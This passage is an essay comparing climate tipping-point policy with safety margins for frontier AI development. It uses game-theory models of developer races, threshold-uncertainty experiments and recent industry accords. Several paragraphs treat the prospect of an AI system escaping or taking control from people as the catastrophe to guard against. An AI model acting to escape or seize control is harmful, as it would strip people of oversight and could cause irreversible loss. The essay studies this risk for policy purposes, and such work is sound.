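Climate researchers have evidence about thresholds from the past that AI researchers lack. Greenland's ice partly collapsed in a warm period that began about 130,000 years ago, when the world was up to about 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. It may also have collapsed in an older period that was up to 2°C warmer and lasted longer. Theory also suggests a threshold. As the ice melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. Below a critical height, the loss continues even if global warming stops.

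Armstrong McKay and colleagues reserve high confidence for climate systems where several independent kinds of evidence agree, including past cases and a range of models. They give low confidence when tipping appears only in particular models or is merely conceivable in simple ones, with no clear past case. By these standards, a catastrophic AI threshold would probably rate low confidence, because the evidence consists mainly of tests on weaker systems and arguments about what a very capable system would do. Low confidence here means weak evidence that tipping is possible, and the harm could still be severe.

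Whether weak evidence justifies a wider margin depends on the developer's decision rule. A developer who is averse to ambiguity should leave a wider margin, but one who maximises expected value may go further when the threshold might not exist. Anyone who cites the lack of a theory for AI as a reason to stop therefore also has to defend a cautious decision rule.

The difference in scale gives clearer support for a wide margin. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whenever and wherever it is emitted, but better algorithms let developers build more capable AI with the same amount of computation. Suppose each tonne emitted next year caused three times as much warming as a tonne emitted this year, the rate at which MIRI assumes algorithms improve. The 130 billion tonnes left in the 1.5°C carbon budget would then last about 1.7 years instead of 3.1.

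Carbon budgets also cap a cumulative total, which most AI limits do not. Every tonne anybody emits counts towards that total, but MIRI's limit applies to each training run separately, so it would allow a thousand runs just below it. Limiting each run separately makes sense if the danger comes from one extremely capable system. However, developers can use what they learn from each run to improve the next, and that knowledge accumulates much as carbon dioxide does. To account for this accumulation, a limit on individual runs needs either a wider margin or separate controls on research.

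Climate measurements are also imperfect. Forster and colleagues put emissions from land-use change at 4.1 billion tonnes in 2025, plus or minus 2.9 billion. But different instruments can check the result, because the gas ends up in the same atmosphere and anybody can measure its concentration. There is no equivalent measurement of the total capability of the world's AI systems, some of which companies keep secret.

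### Warning, delay and retreat

Climate change causes harm long before it reaches the most dangerous thresholds. Sea level has risen 23 centimetres since 1901, and the number of days with marine heatwaves has more than tripled since 1991, according to IGCC. People can see these effects and respond. AI also causes visible harm, but developers can learn little from AI-assisted fraud about when a stronger model could escape human control. Because they get less warning as they approach a threshold, AI developers have more reason to stop early.

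The visible damage from climate change is also a reason to set a narrower margin for AI than for emissions. Cutting emissions prevents heatwaves and floods even if every tipping point is far away, which offsets part of what is given up to keep a climate margin. In the ten-unit example, a developer who stops early gains nothing if the threshold was distant. That would change if AI progress also caused enough ordinary harm. If each unit still added benefits of 20 but caused gradual damage of 12, the first unit would offer a net gain of 8% against a hazard of 10%, and the developer should stay at level 0. Advocates of a wide margin can therefore strengthen their case by counting AI's everyday harms, provided they also count its everyday benefits.

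Ice sheets melt so slowly that it is hard to know whether they are already lost. 张 reports that losing all of West Antarctica's ice would raise the sea by about 5 metres, and losing all of Greenland's by about 7, but over centuries to millennia. A few decades without collapse are therefore almost no evidence that today's temperature is safe. Catastrophe is also delayed in Liski and Salanié's model of an unknown carbon budget, which is why their planner sometimes retreats. If an AI catastrophe would come soon after the threshold is crossed, there is less reason to retreat from the present frontier. But people would also have less time to act, so the margin ahead of the frontier should be wider.

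If a system responds slowly, there can be time to reverse the mistake of crossing its threshold. PIK's *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026) describes research on what happens if warming temporarily exceeds 1.5°C. Systems do not always tip as soon as the temperature passes their thresholds, so many could survive if warming peaked below 2°C and soon fell back under 1.5°C. Ice sheets have the most time because they respond slowly, while coral reefs respond fast and may not survive even a short period of excess heat. The researchers conclude that the temperature should fall to about 1°C above pre-industrial levels in the long run.

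Pulling back can help even after tipping has begun. Deccan Herald (2025) reports that parts of West Antarctica may already have passed the point of collapse, but that cooling could greatly slow the ice loss. Sea level could rise by 3 metres early next century at current emissions, but that rise could take one or two thousand years if warming fell back below 1°C.

Operators might have a similar chance with an AI system that had only just become dangerous, if they noticed and shut it down before it could act. If it took control from people, they could no longer reduce its capability as they can reduce emissions. Copies of a model's files can also remain in circulation after governments ban it, and researchers can't unlearn a method. The possibility of permanent loss, including extinction, to which nobody could adapt, is the strongest reason for a wider margin in AI than in climate policy. The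 loss of ice can be nearly as permanent, although people could adapt by moving away from the coast. Once Greenland has lost enough of its southern ice, regrowing it would take tens of thousands of years and greenhouse gas levels below those before industrialization.

Replacing the world's power stations, vehicles and heating systems takes decades, so climate policymakers have to start cutting emissions long before a limit is reached, whereas a company can halt a training run as soon as it decides to. Where inspectors can detect every large run and order it to stop, this shorter reaction time allows a smaller safety margin for AI, although rapid progress offsets some of the advantage.

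### Gains and substitutes

Other sources can replace much of the energy people get from coal and oil. Further AI progress may offer benefits that no existing technology can, such as the rapid economic growth in Jones's model or the cures for ageing that Bostrom discusses. People could therefore lose far more by giving up AI progress than by cutting emissions, which favours a narrower safety margin for AI.

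How much narrower the margin should be depends on how the gains grow. In the ten-unit example with the even prior, if each unit adds g instead of 20, the best stopping level is 5 − 50/g. Doubling the gain to 40 raises that level from 2.5 to 3.75. Even a very large gain per unit never raises it past 5, because each advance also puts all the earlier gains at risk. If progress instead multiplies what people already have, the limit of 5 no longer applies, and growth of 50% per unit would raise the stopping level to about 7.5. The promise of great wealth is therefore a much stronger argument for advancing if each step makes the next one more valuable, and supporters of a narrow margin have to show that this pattern would continue up to the point where they want to stop.

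Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments phased out the main chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry found substitutes for uses such as refrigeration, so countries could give up the chemicals without giving up refrigerators. PIK reports that the layer is slowly recovering and is within its safe level, although a hole still opens over Antarctica.

Nobody knows whether AI has an equivalent. The specialised systems that MIRI's treaty would allow are partial substitutes, because they may not match a general system that can do research in every field. A wide margin would be easier to keep if people developed better substitutes or found a way to build very capable systems that they could reliably control.

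However, cheaper alternatives are not enough on their own. Renewable energy has spread quickly, but Forster and colleagues report that greenhouse gas emissions still reached a record in 2024. Each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, so even a government that wants a wide safety margin has reason to leave the cuts to others.

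## Keeping a margin when rivals can cross the threshold

A developer who advances keeps most of the gain but exposes everybody to the risk, so stopping early makes everybody safer while that developer bears most of the loss.

Suppose the ten-unit example has two developers. Each unit of progress earns a developer 20, plus another 20 in business taken from a rival who is behind. If the rival stays at level 0, the other developer gains 40 per unit and should stop at level 3.75 instead of 2.5. This raises the chance of ruin from 25% to 37.5% before the rival reacts.

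The rival then does best to go to about 4.7, which gives the first developer a reason to go to 4.9, and both end up at level 5. Neither has taken any business from the other. Each has a 50% chance of surviving with 200, for an expected value of 100. Each had that much before either moved, and could have had 112.5 if both had stopped at 2.5.

Neither developer can avoid the danger by pulling back alone, because the danger depends on the most advanced system anyone has built. A developer who stops at 2.5 while the rival goes to 5 loses business and still faces a 50% chance of ruin. They need an agreement that both have reason to keep.

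### Agreements about an unknown threshold

Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a catastrophic threshold can make climate agreements easier to keep. If every country knows where the threshold is and badly wants to avoid it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", because a country that breaks the agreement brings the disaster on itself too.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold. The students announced non-binding pledges and then chose how many chips to buy.

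| What the students did not know | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips bought | Students who bought fewer than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| Location of the threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Cooperation broke down when groups did not know the location of the threshold, but not when they were uncertain only about the size of the loss. Of the 20 groups that did not know the location, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all four suffered the loss. The groups that did not know the location had proposed an average target of about 167 chips, which was higher than the average target in groups that knew it.

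When the threshold is known to be 150 and the other students buy 135 chips, whether everybody loses €15 depends on the last student's 15 chips. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of that loss by at most one percentage point, which is worth at most €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, the buyer gets back at most €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs €1. The chip is worth up to €2 to the whole group, so the group should want it even though no member gains by buying it.

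Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty an agreement can survive. Full cooperation can sustain itself only if

width of the uncertain range ≤ loss ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − its direct benefit to the buyer)

With these prizes and prices, the limit is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The experiment compared ranges above and below this limit.

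| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the two papers probably share those groups. In the 145 to 155 games, the six groups that were not certain to succeed each had at least a 30% chance of success. In the 140 to 160 games, every group lost.

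Under many cautious rules, not knowing where the threshold lies is a reason to stop early. But it also makes each developer's restraint less likely to be what prevents the catastrophe, which weakens the reason to keep an agreement. Research that narrows the range might not help until the range is quite small, since cutting it from 30 chips to 20 in the experiment didn't save any group.

The limit depends on the loss, however. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation could in theory have sustained itself even with the widest range. Extinction is an enormous loss, so an agreement on AI might survive much more uncertainty than these games suggest, unless the private gains from advancing are enormous too. A larger loss would still not guarantee cooperation, because buying no chips would remain an equilibrium.

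Other experiments qualify the result. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's students also knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, whereas nobody knows the probabilities for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they don't know the probabilities, while others find no significant difference.

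### When the threat of disaster holds people back

Diekert reaches a more hopeful conclusion about several people sharing the reservoir described earlier. They can't make binding agreements and don't know how much use would ruin it, but they know how much has proved safe.

Users of the reservoir can reach two equilibria. In the aggressive one, everybody takes as much as possible at once, because nobody wants to leave water for the others. In the cautious one, users increase their use at most once and then stay at that level, because ruining the reservoir would end their own supply too. If the present level is valuable enough, they never increase it, and neither would a single owner.

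Users can have reason to be cautious without fully trusting each other. In Diekert's example with ten users, caution is the better choice at many safe levels even for a user who thinks the others will more likely than not take everything.

The table uses the same reservoir as before, with 100 units and every threshold equally likely. It shows the cautious equilibrium when 30 units a year have already proved safe.

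| Users | Increase in total use | Chance of ruin | Safe level at which nobody goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 units | 13% | 38.5 units |
| 2 | 15.0 units | 21% | 42.9 units |
| 5 | 32.5 units | 46% | 52.9 units |
| 10 | 61.7 units | 88% | 63.6 units |

With many users, even the "cautious" equilibrium can be reckless, because each user keeps the extra water they take but shares the risk with the others. But once the safe level is high enough, even ten users don't go beyond it.

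Diekert's users cooperate more easily than the students for two main reasons. They start from a level they know is safe and can stay there by not taking more, whereas the students were heading for a loss and had to pay to avoid it. The reservoir also supplies water every year, so a user who ruins it loses all future supply, while the students played for real only once.

AI development resembles the reservoir if today's frontier is safe and developers can stay there by not building anything stronger. But Diekert's users aren't harmed when somebody else takes more, as long as the reservoir survives, while an AI company that stops advancing may lose its customers to rivals. In the two-developer example without this competition, neither developer would leave level 0 if it were worth at least 200 to each of them. With competition, they would still stay, but only if level 0 were worth at least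 400 to each.

### Races for a prize

Rivals faced a similar choice during the Second World War, when physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, was willing to proceed if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated the risk so precisely, because it depended mainly on whether the physicists had the right theory.

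In Polborn's model, each player chooses how powerful to make a technology. A catastrophe hits everyone if the most powerful version exceeds an unknown threshold. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and player i's chance of winning is

(power of i)^α / (sum of every player's power^α)

The exponent α measures how decisive a lead is. With two players, the one with a 5% lead wins about 54% of the time if α is 3 and about 81% if α is 30.

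A player who is less powerful than the leader can catch up without adding to the danger, so all players end up at the same level. The player who values the prize most determines that level, however cautious the others are. Suppose that this player values winning at only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, and that risk rises evenly with power. Polborn's formula then gives these risks for the safest equilibrium:

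| Players | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single player would take no risk, because power is useful only for beating others. Almost all the danger therefore comes from competition, and it is greatest when a small lead decides who wins.

In the model, two rivals are worse than ten, because with more rivals a small increase in power is less likely to change who wins. That result depends on how the model treats companies' resources, so it is not a good reason to encourage more AI companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that a more fragmented industry puts more of those resources into speed and raises the risk.

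Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger catastrophe may not deter racers at all. Suppose two players can each deploy AGI, which is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, costs 10 to deploy, and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each player 1,000.

| What happens | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| I deploy first | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130 |
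| My rival deploys first | −0.2 × 1,000 = −200 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 |

Deploying first has an expected loss, but a smaller one than letting the rival deploy first. If the harm from a disaster is raised to 10,000, both payoffs fall by 1,800, so deploying first is still better by 70. Tan calls the situations in which players race despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes this region larger because AGI would have to be more valuable to be worth deploying, while the decision to race stays the same.

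This gets worse when a company believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to reduce its expected damage by another 100. The larger the potential disaster, the more reason it then has to go faster. The company might be right that it is more careful, but its rivals can easily believe the same about themselves.

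The argument's weak point is its assumption that somebody will deploy. Neither player would want to go first if they expected the other to wait, because a payoff of −130 is worse than 0. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their players choose before a race has begun, while the players in the suicide region are already racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a country that races because it thinks its rival inevitably will may be helping to cause the rival to race.

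Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how greater danger can restrain rivals. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other is doing. The danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of a safety level that rises steadily as research progresses. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find among strategies that depend on the current situation. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and a slower pace that stays within the safety level can both be equilibria. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

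Whether danger deters a race depends largely on whether a rival would respond to restraint. Unlike real developers, the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safety level is. In the model, restraint is also harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### What companies and governments have agreed

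Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh write that the leaders of several rival companies supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

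These two positions are consistent because, in the two-developer example, a company loses by stopping alone but gains if both stop. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, makes the same point about companies that race while asking for regulation. It also reports that one company's commitment to caution should make its rivals slow down if they believe it. Dropping a commitment makes the next one harder to believe, so in avoiding the disadvantage of pausing, Anthropic may also have lost some influence over its rivals.

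The joint agreements reached so far don't set a margin. On 29 September, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

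Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement contains no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In Polborn's model, the most eager developer determines the common level of risk. If that is right, an agreement without several leading competitors would do little even if it set a limit. Shared alerts could still be useful, because rivals who learn about each other's problems have more reason to expect restraint.

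Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a speed limit could reduce the risk. Gan uses the scenario described earlier, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, but with three companies racing each other. A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' combined payoff would lengthen development to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If the companies still chose their own speeds but arriving early no longer helped them win the prize, the risk would be 12%.

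Audits achieve much less in this model because each company still gains as much from speed. Even if every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, because the companies would respond to the greater safety by racing faster.

### When stopping alone still helps

A unilateral margin can lower the total risk even if it can't make development safe. In the two-developer example, if one developer stops early, the other has less reason to go as far.

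| What the developers do | Chance of ruin | Expected value for the one who stops early | Expected value for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at 2.5 | 25% | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| One stops at 2.5 | 44% | 63 | 127 |
| One stays at 0 | 37.5% | 16 | 156 |
| Both race to 5 | 50% | 100 | 100 |

If only one developer stops at 2.5, it achieves a quarter of the risk reduction that a joint limit would bring and gives up more than a third of what the race would have been worth to it. Stopping earlier reduces the risk further, but the developer's losses rise steeply.

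That reduction depends on the rival responding. If the rival goes to level 5 regardless, stopping alone achieves nothing, because the rival's system is just as dangerous on its own. A developer with a lead can gain time by pausing, since the frontier stays where it is until somebody catches up. The time gained equals the length of the lead, which could be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead over China is six months. The time is mostly wasted unless it is likely to produce better safety methods or a joint agreement.

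Stopping alone helps more reliably when each developer's systems are a separate source of danger. Gan assumes this, so a company that holds back removes its own share of the risk whatever the others do. If one of the three companies adopted the slow pace and the others continued at full speed, Gan's formula gives a total risk of about 61%, down from 75%. Gan also finds that a small slowdown by one company can make its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of what each company stands to lose. With three companies, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a company's stake.

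Stopping alone can raise the risk if it gives the lead to a more careless rival. Anyone who rejects a unilateral pause for this reason should have evidence that the rival is more careless and would advance anyway, since this belief is convenient for a company that wants to continue.

A conditional commitment avoids some of these problems. A company could promise to stop at a stated level if named rivals accept the same limit and inspectors can check it. The company gives up little if the rivals refuse, and the rivals learn that it would respond to their restraint. The promise gives no protection until its conditions are met, so it can only supplement whatever margin the company is willing to keep by itself.

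A joint limit also has to be lower to allow for the possibility of cheating. If a developer in the ten-unit example can secretly advance two units a year and inspectors take six months to notice, the cheater gains one unit before anyone responds. To keep everyone from passing 2.5, the agreement has to set its limit at 1.5.

Inspections also work best while the threshold is still far off. Tan finds that reliable monitoring eases a race when no rival is close to deploying AGI, because each side can see that it has time. Near the end, a country that learns from monitoring that its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan proposes sharing the prize. If the winner in the earlier example had to give half of the 100 to its rival, deploying first would be worth −170 and waiting −160, so neither side would hurry. But the rivals would have to agree on the division while each still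 hoped to win everything, and the winner would have to honour it after gaining the power to refuse.
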